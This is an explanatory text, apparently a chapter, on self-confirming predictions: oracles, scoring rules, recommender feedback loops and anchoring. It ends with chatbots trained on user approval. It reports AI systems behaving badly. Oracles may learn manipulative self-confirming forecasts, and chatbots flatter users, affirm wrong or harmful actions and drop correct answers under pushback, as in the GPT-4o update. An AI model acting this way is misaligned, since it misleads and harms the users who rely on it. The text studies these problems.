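Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the model's influence on the data is small enough compared with how sharply the error measure penalises departures from the best model. The stable and optimal models are then fairly close together. If the influence is stronger, retraining can swing back and forth indefinitely. A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes several extensions of this result, including one in which wrong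 predictions make users trust a model less, which changes its influence.

Hardt shows that retraining can recover useful information even when a model's predictions strongly influence the outcome. The main requirement is that the outcome also depends partly on something the model does not affect. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. This increases their viewing time but does not change the quality of the videos, which also affects how long people watch.

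Suppose that without prominent placement, viewers would watch one video for 5 minutes and another for 2, and that placement adds half of whatever time the platform predicts. The platform starts with the order wrong, predicting 2 minutes for the better video and 8 for the worse one. Visitors then watch each for 6 minutes. After retraining on this result, the platform predicts 6 minutes for both, and visitors watch the better video for 8 minutes and the worse one for 5. The predictions eventually settle at 10 minutes and 4 minutes. The order is now right and the predictions are accurate, but placement accounts for half of each figure.

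The retraining history shows how strong the influence was. The prediction for the better video rose by 4 minutes in the first round and 2 in the second. The second increase was half the first, which means that promotion adds half the predicted time to actual viewing time. Someone who saw only the final, accurate prediction couldn't work this out. If promotion added more than the whole predicted time, the predictions would grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions prevents this and still recovers the relative quality of the videos.

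These results depend on how people respond. If promotion helps some videos more than others, retraining may settle on the wrong order. A video worth 4 minutes will end up at 8 if promotion adds half the predicted time, while one worth only 3 minutes will end up at 12 if promotion adds three quarters. If the strength of promotion also changes over time, inferring it from the ratio of successive changes requires further assumptions. Hardt covers some more complicated responses, but not a bank run with two stable forecasts, where the result depends on the starting point. The song market may be closer to the hopeful case, since the best songs recovered from an inverted chart.

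### AI systems that only answer questions

Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI systems safer by limiting them to answering questions. Such a system, called an *oracle*, would give information and leave people to decide what to do. But its forecasts can still affect what happens if people act on them.

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on several designs for such systems, argues that self-confirming answers can be arbitrarily bad. *Predicting perverse donors* illustrates this with a rich donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give. He then tears up the cheque and writes another for £1 less than the charity predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing. If he instead gave £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction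 would be £2,000,000.

In both versions the donor departs from the prediction by only £1, but a forecaster who insists on accuracy ends up £1,000,000 away from what he had intended to give. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference. Allowing approximate predictions doesn't restore the connection to that amount, because if being within £1 counts as accurate, every prediction from zero to £2,000,000 is acceptable.

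Armstrong concedes that real donors rarely behave like this, and that people's plans usually limit how far a forecast can move them. The more plausible danger is a forecast that makes someone change plans completely. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, she may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which then earns nothing. If it predicts ten million, she may look for the one risky project that could earn so much and put all her money into it. If the project succeeds, she will conclude that the system had information about the opportunity, though it may have had none.

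One reader objected that a system trained on past records couldn't find such answers, because the records would contain nothing like them. Armstrong replied that it could learn gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn which ordinary answers people tend to make true, then move on to less ordinary ones. It could do this without intending to manipulate anyone. How far it would go depends on how it was trained and how readily people acted on its answers, and the argument includes no estimate of either.

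### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Whether an AI system learns to make such forecasts depends partly on how its developers score them. Forecasters have long used *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to someone who reports the probability they believe. Under one such rule, squared error, a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.1² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 90% minimizes their expected error by reporting 90%.

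This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules has relied on it since. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when the assumption fails, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

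The table illustrates how this works with five of the newspaper's bank-run forecasts. It gives the expected squared error of each, using the formula from Oesterheld and colleagues. Lower errors are better.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

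A forecast that a run is certain gets the best score. It is inaccurate, because the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding one, and it is also the worst forecast for the bank. A 10% forecast would be accurate and would probably leave the bank open, but its expected error is larger.

Slightly exaggerating an accurate forecast removes much more expected squared error than it adds. Suppose the newspaper moves from the accurate forecast of 90% to 91%. The actual chance of a run becomes 90.6%, so the forecast is wrong by about 0.4 of a percentage point, which adds only about 0.00001 to the expected squared error. But a run is now slightly more certain and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected squared error by about 0.005.

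Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast scores best in some situations, even if only one forecast would be accurate. Under fairly general assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecasts were typically about as inaccurate as a forecast that wrongly moves 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulations assumed simple, linear responses to the forecast, so they show that the errors can be large, but not how large they would be for a real bank.

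For events with two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But the rule has to penalise errors near some probabilities far more heavily than errors near others. An employer using it with a human expert might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy near two thirds and a few cents on accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the rules for two outcomes may favour one accurate forecast over another, such as a forecast of a 90% chance of a run over a forecast of 10%.

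Developers can avoid rewarding exaggeration by training a system to match the results of its last forecast while treating those results as fixed. The system is then not rewarded for making events more predictable. This procedure moved the newspaper's forecast from 50% down to 10%, or from 70% up to 90%. The forecasts become accurate either way, and the training doesn't favour the more harmful outcome, but which outcome results still depends on the newspaper's starting forecast.

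### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that is rewarded only for answers no human sees. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance that the answer goes only to an automatic scoring system, which waits for the event and then rewards the AI system based on how accurate the answer was. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the AI system gets no reward.

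The AI system doesn't know in advance whether anyone will read its answer, so it has to give the answer that would score best if nobody did. An unread answer can't calm depositors or frighten a company's owner, so the system can increase its reward only by predicting what would happen without its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies earned from 0 to 25 units. If investors read it, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would usually earn 6 units and investors read a prediction of 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error on these fell to zero.

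The counterfactual oracle's error on published predictions persisted. Once it had learned that a company would earn 6 on its own, it predicted 6 each time, and each time investors saw the company earn 7.8. Ordinary retraining on published results would have removed this error by raising the prediction to 10.5, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Investors would then have seen the company earn exactly what was predicted, but the prediction would have been 75% higher than what the company could earn without it. The counterfactual oracle gives investors a useful estimate of what the company would earn on its own, but its forecasts look consistently wrong.

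Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the question. An investor who wants to know if a company is sound needs the 6, while a tax office that wants to know next year's revenue needs the 7.8. If investors judge the system by how well its published forecasts match events, they may abandon it for a competitor that predicts 10.5 and is always right.

The design also limits which questions people can ask. A machine must be able to score the answer without human help, so the question has to be precise and the result measurable. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. The system trains only on hidden answers, so if people read 99 out of 100 answers, only one question in 100 contributes to training. People also have to do without the hidden answers, which may include one they urgently need.

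When an oracle's answer is hidden, the person who asked will be tempted to put the same question to another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle could learn to predict it. It would then be rewarded for predicting what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, which may be self-confirming. This is hard to prevent if different organisations run the two oracles. A newspaper could hide its own forecast of a bank run, but depositors would still react to a rival paper's forecast.

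## Recommenders judged by responses they have shaped

A forecast of a bank run can at least be checked against a public event, since anyone can see whether the bank has failed. When a website predicts that a woman will give a film four stars, the prediction can be checked only against her own rating, and she has usually seen the prediction before she rates the film.

Recommender systems are software that predicts what a person will like or click on and uses those predictions to choose what to show. A common method, *collaborative filtering*, looks for people whose past ratings resemble the user's and assumes the user will like what they liked. Developers compare the predictions with the ratings users give later, and consider the system accurate if the differences are small. They also train the next version on those ratings. But the predictions may have changed how users rated a film, and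 they helped decide which films users saw.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, to rate films they had already rated. Sami (2009) reports in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a set of lecture slides, that people gave about 60% of the films the same rating as before. For some films, the site displayed a "prediction" that was the user's old rating moved one point up or down. People tended to move their new rating in the same direction. Some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*.

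When people rated films for the first time, their ratings also leaned towards the displayed prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it. Displaying an accurate prediction made people more likely to repeat their old ratings. Even a system that doesn't skew its predictions therefore gets more agreement by displaying them than it would by hiding them.

Users were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were wrong, and the researchers concluded that a dishonest site would lose their trust in the long run. But if someone flooded a site with fake praise for a film, disappointed viewers would bring its score back down more slowly than people had assumed, because they would shift their own ratings towards the fake score.

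MovieLens users often rated films from memory, and might have relied on a displayed number when they no longer remembered a film well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, therefore had people rate something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but which was actually 1.5 or 4.5, assigned at random. A control group of 29 people saw no number and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

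| When the number appeared | Average rating from people who saw 1.5 | Average rating from people who saw 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, with a warning that it was tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Psychologists call this effect of a number on a later judgement *anchoring*. It was about as strong when the number appeared after the episode as before it. The number therefore seems to have influenced how people turned their impressions into star ratings, and probably didn't change how funny they found the jokes.

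When the researchers described the system as an early version whose predictions were tentative, the difference between the two groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. So the influence seems to depend on how much people trust the system. If so, trust can reinforce itself, because people who trust a system give ratings closer to its predictions, and the closer match looks like a reason to trust it.

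In this experiment, the low number lowered ratings significantly compared with the control group, but the high number did not raise them significantly. In a second experiment, 197 other people watched shows that a real recommender system had picked for them, and the researchers moved some of the displayed predictions 1.5 stars up or down. Relative to the system's real predictions, people who saw a raised number rated their show about half a star higher than people who saw a lowered one. This time, the effect was similar in both directions. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction. Across the three experiments, ratings moved by between a sixth and a third of the change in the displayed number.

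### How anchoring flatters a prediction

When displayed predictions pull viewers' ratings toward them, a system looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a reported rating is 70% the viewer's real opinion and 30% the displayed prediction. A viewer whose real opinion of a show is 2.5 stars sees a prediction of 4.5. She reports 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 3.1 stars. The developers measure an error of 1.4 stars, but the prediction is 2 stars away from her real opinion.

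Under this assumption, every error shrinks by 30% even though the predictions haven't improved. Squared error, which many developers measure, shrinks by about half.

A uniform discount would leave the ranking of different systems unchanged if developers tested them all under the same conditions, but they do not always do so. Suppose the system on a live site is wrong by 1 star on average, but the developers measure an error of 0.7 stars because users see its predictions. They then test a new system on volunteers who see no predictions, and measure its full average error of 0.8 stars. The old system appears more accurate even though the new one is better.

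Tests on old ratings are also misleading. The viewer in the example left a rating of 3.1 in the database. A new system that correctly put her taste at 2.5 would seem wrong by 0.6 stars, while one that predicted 3.1 would get a perfect score.

### The illusion of confirmation

Users can make the same mistake as developers when they judge a source for themselves. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, studied this mistake with human advisers. Forty students acted as advisers and guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. Each adviser had two advisees. One made her own guess before seeing the adviser's, while the other saw the adviser's guess first. Both then estimated the probability that the true year fell within a range around the adviser's guess, such as 1910 to 1930 for a guess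 of 1920.

By then both advisees had the same information, namely their own knowledge and the adviser's guess. But those who saw the adviser's guess before making their own gave an average probability of 53.1%, compared with 48.1% for those who guessed first. The true year was within the range only 18.5% of the time.

Koehler and Beauregard call this an *illusion of confirmation*. Half of the guesses from people who had seen the adviser's guess were within 10 years of it, compared with 50 years for people who had guessed first. Those who had seen it seem to have taken this closeness as a sign that the adviser was right, although the adviser's guess had largely produced it. The house buyer who estimated a price after looking up an online valuation was in the same position.

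These advisees may have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to rely on the adviser. To test this, Koehler and Beauregard ran another experiment with 88 students, in which everyone could use the adviser's guess in a final answer. They also asked the students who saw the adviser's guess first to say what they would have guessed without it. The students couldn't do this. Half of their supposedly independent guesses were within 20 years of the adviser's, while half of the guesses that really were independent were within 55 years. Students who saw the adviser's guess first were again more confident in the adviser (54.4% versus 48.8%), and the closeness of their "independent" guesses to the adviser's statistically accounted for the whole difference.

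The illusion persisted in an experiment that asked some students how much the adviser had influenced each guess, even though their most common answer was 10 out of 10. People knew they were following the adviser but underestimated how much.

The illusion was also small, adding between 3 and 6 percentage points to people's confidence, while even those who guessed first were about 30 points too confident. Part of that larger error may have been another case of anchoring, because students marked their answers on a scale that started at 50%. Koehler and Beauregard add that being pulled towards an adviser may sometimes improve people's guesses, since people usually give too little weight to others' opinions.

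### What the system never shows

Anchoring alone would not stop a system from correcting itself. The show with a predicted rating of 4.5 received a 3.1 from a viewer whose taste was 2.5. If the system uses each rating as its next prediction, the next two viewers with the same taste will report 2.68 and 2.55, so the prediction soon comes close to 2.5. This works only while people keep watching the show. If the prediction had started at 1.5, the system might never have recommended the show and so would not have received the ratings needed to correct the error.

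A recommender's choice of what to show can create its own evidence. Suppose a music service has two new songs that people like equally, and half of those who see either song play it. By chance, the service shows song A to 550 of its first 1,000 listeners and song B to the other 450, and records 275 plays of A and 225 of B. The developers retrain the system on these counts. It then shows the song with more plays so much more often that the ratio of displays in each round is the square of the ratio of plays in the round before.

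| Round | Listeners who see A | Listeners who see B | Plays of A | Plays of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 275 | 225 |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 691 | 309 | 345 | 155 |
| 4 | 833 | 167 | 416 | 84 |
| 5 | 961 | 39 | 481 | 19 |

By the fifth round, song A seems about 25 times as popular as song B. The total stays at 500 plays in every round, so the developers get no warning from it. The growth in A's lead depends on how strongly the system favours the leader. If it displayed the songs in proportion to their plays, A would keep its lead of 55 to 45 indefinitely. That loop would be stable but still self-confirming, because the plays would always seem to justify the displays.

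Dividing plays by displays would show that both songs have a rate of 50%. But a system that does this can still go wrong if it stops collecting data too soon. Suppose 55% of listeners would play B and 50% would play A. The service tries each song on ten listeners and from then on displays only the one with the higher rate. About a quarter of the time, B will get four plays or fewer in its trial. If A gets five, the service chooses A. More data will keep A's rate near 50%, but B's will stay at 40% or lower because the service no longer displays it. Later data can correct a trial rate that was too high, but not one so low that the service dropped the song.

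*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes two viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, a recommender system first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, which they also rate highly. Every recommendation succeeds, but the system has treated the two viewers as identical and missed half of what each of them likes.

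### Simulations of the loop

Researchers first studied the long-run effects of this process mainly with mathematical models and simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Because the researchers had created those tastes, they could compare what each user chose with what would have suited that user best.

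When they trained a system only once, users with similar profiles chose slightly more of the same items at first, but the effect faded. When they retrained it after every round, the overlap kept growing beyond what ideal recommendations would have produced, with no matching benefit to users. This happened with every kind of system they tried except one that recommended at random. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like those of users with similar profiles.

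Chaney and colleagues also point out that recommenders score better when tested on data from a similar recommender. For example, researchers often compare new methods using ratings from MovieLens, which uses collaborative filtering. Other collaborative filtering systems will probably do better on those ratings than they deserve.

Their model kept users' tastes fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if recommendations also changed tastes. In their simulations, a user whose interest in an item is *μ* clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance and an interest of 1 means a 73% chance. Suppose each click adds 0.01 to the user's interest and each failure to click subtracts 0.01. At an interest of 1, her interest rises by an average of 0.0046 each time she sees the item.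 At −1 it falls by the same amount, so a slight liking or dislike tends to grow.

Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions of this sort, a user's interest in an item will move arbitrarily far from where it started if the system never stops showing it. Random recommendations also have this effect, but slowly. In this analysis, interests become extreme fastest when the system knows them exactly and always recommends the items that interest users most. Accuracy therefore doesn't prevent the problem, since such a system would describe its users correctly at every step while changing them faster than a less accurate one.

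These conclusions assume that seeing an item strengthens whatever feeling a person already has about it, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real people. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that in the earlier model a response to one item reveals nothing about similar items, although collaborative filtering relies on such similarities. They built a model that includes these similarities and also found no stable resting point. In their model, the preferences in the system's profile of a user keep getting stronger unless the profile starts out completely blank.

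More recent simulations start from real behaviour. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two more years of choices with eight recommender systems, retrained monthly. Each simulation fixed how often people followed the recommendations, and the rates ranged from never to always.

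Barlacchi and colleagues found that simulated people's consumption became less varied over the two years, whichever system they used. Yet at the end, those who had followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. A company that compared heavy and light users at that point could still conclude that its system broadened people's tastes.

It also became less varied when nobody followed the recommendations, so the recommender can't be the cause in that case. The cause may be the model's rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options people consider from items that are popular with everyone and another 40% from items they have often chosen before. A decline in variety therefore isn't enough to blame the recommender.

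Recommendations most clearly affected which products sold. A Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all items sell equally to nearly 1 when one item gets all the sales. With one system on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. When people followed this system 80% of the time instead of 20%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in a sample the researchers examined, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Other systems directed some purchases towards niche products, and the effects on Last.fm were milder. On both sites, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to approach a limit.

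### Engagement and what people want

Most platforms rely less on star ratings than on *engagement*, which includes clicks, viewing time and return visits. Engagement data is plentiful and takes users no effort to provide. But it is weak evidence that a recommendation was good, for the same reason that a client's satisfaction is weak evidence that an astrologer's advice is sound. People click on things they are glad to have seen, but also on things that alarm or annoy them.

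A click can count against a recommendation. Suppose a reader opens 30% of the posts she would be glad to see and 40% of those that will only make her angry. A click then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, so each click makes it less likely that she wanted the post. A system that treats clicks as approval will show her more posts that anger her, and her clicks will seem to confirm its choice. Messages between OkCupid users were also a weak sign of compatibility, because the displayed match percentage had encouraged people to write them.

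In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) compared engagement on Twitter, now X, with what users said they wanted. They asked users about posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had selected and posts that the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking selected more posts that expressed strong emotion or hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had selected for them.

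Milli and colleagues then considered ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This would have reduced anger and hostility, but it might have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views like their own. Stated preferences are therefore a useful check on engagement, but not a definitive measure of what is good for users.

Engagement and users' interests don't always conflict. Kalimeris and colleagues report an experiment on a large video recommender at Facebook, in which reducing people's exposure to potentially objectionable videos increased engagement by up to 2%. The unmodified system had been showing people more of these videos than was best even for engagement. The company found this out by departing from the system's usual choices, just as the waiter could test his judgement only by reversing his service. Chatbot developers who train on users' thumbs-up ratings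 rely on a signal similar to engagement.

### Experiments on real feeds

Randomised experiments have found much smaller effects than the simplest models of feeds predict. Those models imply that years of use should have left most people with extreme tastes and opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. The experiments were short, so they can't rule out small effects that build up over years.

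Changes to a real feed can have measurable effects within days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension raised or lowered the position of posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is far less than the runaway growth in the models.

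An experiment on X also showed that the usual way of measuring a feed's influence, switching its algorithm off, can miss lasting effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. People who switched the other way did not move back. One reason was that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

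Turning an algorithm off therefore does not restore the feed people would have had without it. A company that tried this with long-standing users and saw no change in their opinions might conclude that its algorithm had no influence, even though part of that influence remained in the feed. The same problem affects the chronological feed Milli and colleagues used for comparison, because the algorithm may have suggested some of the accounts in it.

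Real feeds rarely become extreme, partly because readers get bored and attitudes can become only so extreme. Trilling adds that many designers prevent monotony by including some randomness or limiting how much of the feed they personalise. Friends, jobs and other news sources also influence people from outside the loop. Results vary between platforms too. Trilling cites a study that found recommendations of increasingly extreme content on YouTube but not on Reddit or Gab. Damping and reinforcing loops can operate in the same feed, and which is stronger has to be measured.

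Most of these experiments test whether feeds change people's opinions, but a recommender can shape the evidence about itself without doing so. In the example of the two songs, nobody's taste changed, but the service's records still showed one song as 25 times as popular as the other. Small effects on opinion are reassuring about users, but they don't show that a recommender can be judged fairly by its own statistics.

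### Exploring and reweighting

One remedy is to show people some items that the system would not have chosen. Suppose the music service displays song B, whose measured rate is an unlucky 40%, to 50 people a day regardless of that rate. After four days the song will have about 110 more plays from 200 displays, and its measured rate will be about 54%, close to the true 55%. The service can then correctly rate B above A.

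Engineers call this *exploration*. It lowers the quality of recommendations, because most random choices are worse than the system's usual ones. If people play 50% of the songs the system selects and 20% of randomly chosen songs, making 5% of recommendations random lowers the overall rate to 48.5%. Making every recommendation random would break the loop completely, but as Krauth and colleagues say, users would find the result unacceptable.

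A more efficient method is to explore where there is the least data. Some systems give each item a score equal to its average success so far plus a bonus that shrinks as more people see it. A song shown ten times gets a large bonus and another chance, while the score of one shown ten thousand times depends mostly on its average. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of exploration partly for fairness. Groups that a system serves badly can get worse recommendations with each round of retraining, and uncertainty about what they like is a reason to show them a wider variety.

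Exploration corrects the system's estimates, but it doesn't stop recommendations from changing people. Jiang and colleagues found that exploration can even speed up the drift towards extremes, because random trials help a system discover the items people get most hooked on. They suggest limiting how often anyone sees the same item, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

Developers can also correct the data before training on them. Suppose 100 horror fans would each give a film 5 stars and 100 other people would each give it 2, so its true average is 3.5. The system recommends it to 90 of the fans and 10 of the others. The recorded average is 4.7, because nearly all the ratings come from fans. If the developers know that each fan had a 90% chance of seeing the film and each of the others had a 10% chance, they can divide each rating's weight by the rater's chance of seeing the film.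 The 90 fans then count as 100 people, and so do the 10 others, which brings the average back to 3.5.

This method requires a record of how likely the system was to show each item to each person, and Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to keep such information. The method also becomes unreliable when the probabilities are small. Each of the ten non-fans stands for ten people, so one unusual rating can noticeably shift the average. If the system could show the film only to fans, weighting could not reveal what others would think of it, so the method works best together with exploration.

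Krauth and colleagues designed a version that avoids some of these difficulties. They note that past ratings influence new recommendations only through the system's estimates of what users like, so their method adjusts for those estimates. Developers can add it to an existing system by changing the weights used in training. Unlike the standard methods, it can be used even when a system recommends each item to a person only once. In simulations, it produced better recommendations than earlier corrections. Chaney and colleagues had also found, in a preliminary test, that weighting could make recommendations more useful and users' choices less alike. Both results come from simulated users with stable tastes.

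Reweighting can't repair an anchored rating, because the number on the screen has changed the rating. In the earlier example, developers who knew that the prediction made up 30% of the viewer's report could recover her taste by calculating (3.1 − 0.3 × 4.5)/0.7 = 2.5. But the prediction's influence varies from person to person. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed number and the shift in the ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants. A simpler approach would be to hide the predictions from a random sample of users until they have given their ratings, and to judge the system on those ratings alone.

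## Chatbots trained on what users approve of

A film site can hide its predicted rating until a viewer has given her own. Chatbot developers can't do the same, because users have to read an answer before they can judge it, and the answer may flatter them. If the developers train the chatbot to give answers that users like, it may learn to flatter them more.

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreement is not always sycophantic, since users are often right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists forms of sycophancy that researchers have measured, such as agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a quarrel, and supporting users' existing political views. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that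 ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when a user simply asked "are you sure?"

### How approval becomes behaviour

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, many developers train it on people's judgements, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

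1. People judge answers. Paid raters may choose the better of two answers to the same question, or users may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Developers turn these judgements into a reward signal. They usually train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, because asking a person every time would cost too much.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

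This can produce a sycophantic chatbot even if nobody wants one, because strong training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The odds in its favour are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. In a standard form of RLHF, full training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing by 1.22 to the power *k*, which is larger if developers give the reward more weight relative to keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour. A chatbot that originally agreed half the time will agree 55% of the time if *k* is 1, 88% if *k* is 10, and 98% if *k* is 20.

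### Testing an update on the people it pleases

Before releasing an update, developers often run an *A/B test*, in which a random sample of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. Because the sample is random, the test can reliably show whether users like the new version more, but not why.

Suppose 100 users each tell a chatbot something they believe, and 30 of them are wrong. Users approve of 90% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of the answers that correct them. The developers are considering two updates. One would make the chatbot explain corrections so well that users approve of 90% of those too, and the other would make it agree with everybody.

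| Version | Wrong beliefs corrected | Answers users approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot | 30 of 30 | 78% |
| Update that explains corrections better | 30 of 30 | 90% |
| Update that agrees with everybody | 0 of 30 | 90% |

The A/B test gives the same result for both updates, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Testing more users would measure the 90% more precisely but would not help tell the updates apart. The 30 people who could reveal the difference don't know they are wrong.

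### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping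 sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. The thumbs signal probably made the problem worse, but it may not have been the main cause.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

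The testers' warning was also just a feeling, but their reactions were not part of the new reward signal. They also knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and could compare the model with it. If such testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 3. That makes it better evidence than any number of thumbs-up clicks with a ratio of 1.

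OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored the response over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. In a separate statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them adjust the chatbot's personality.

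Long-term satisfaction is a better standard than an immediate click, because some bad advice becomes obvious within weeks. But Luettgau and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may stay satisfied with advice that did nothing for them.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much users preferred the flattering model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often models take the user's side and how people respond when they do.

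Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For one set of questions, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that each of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

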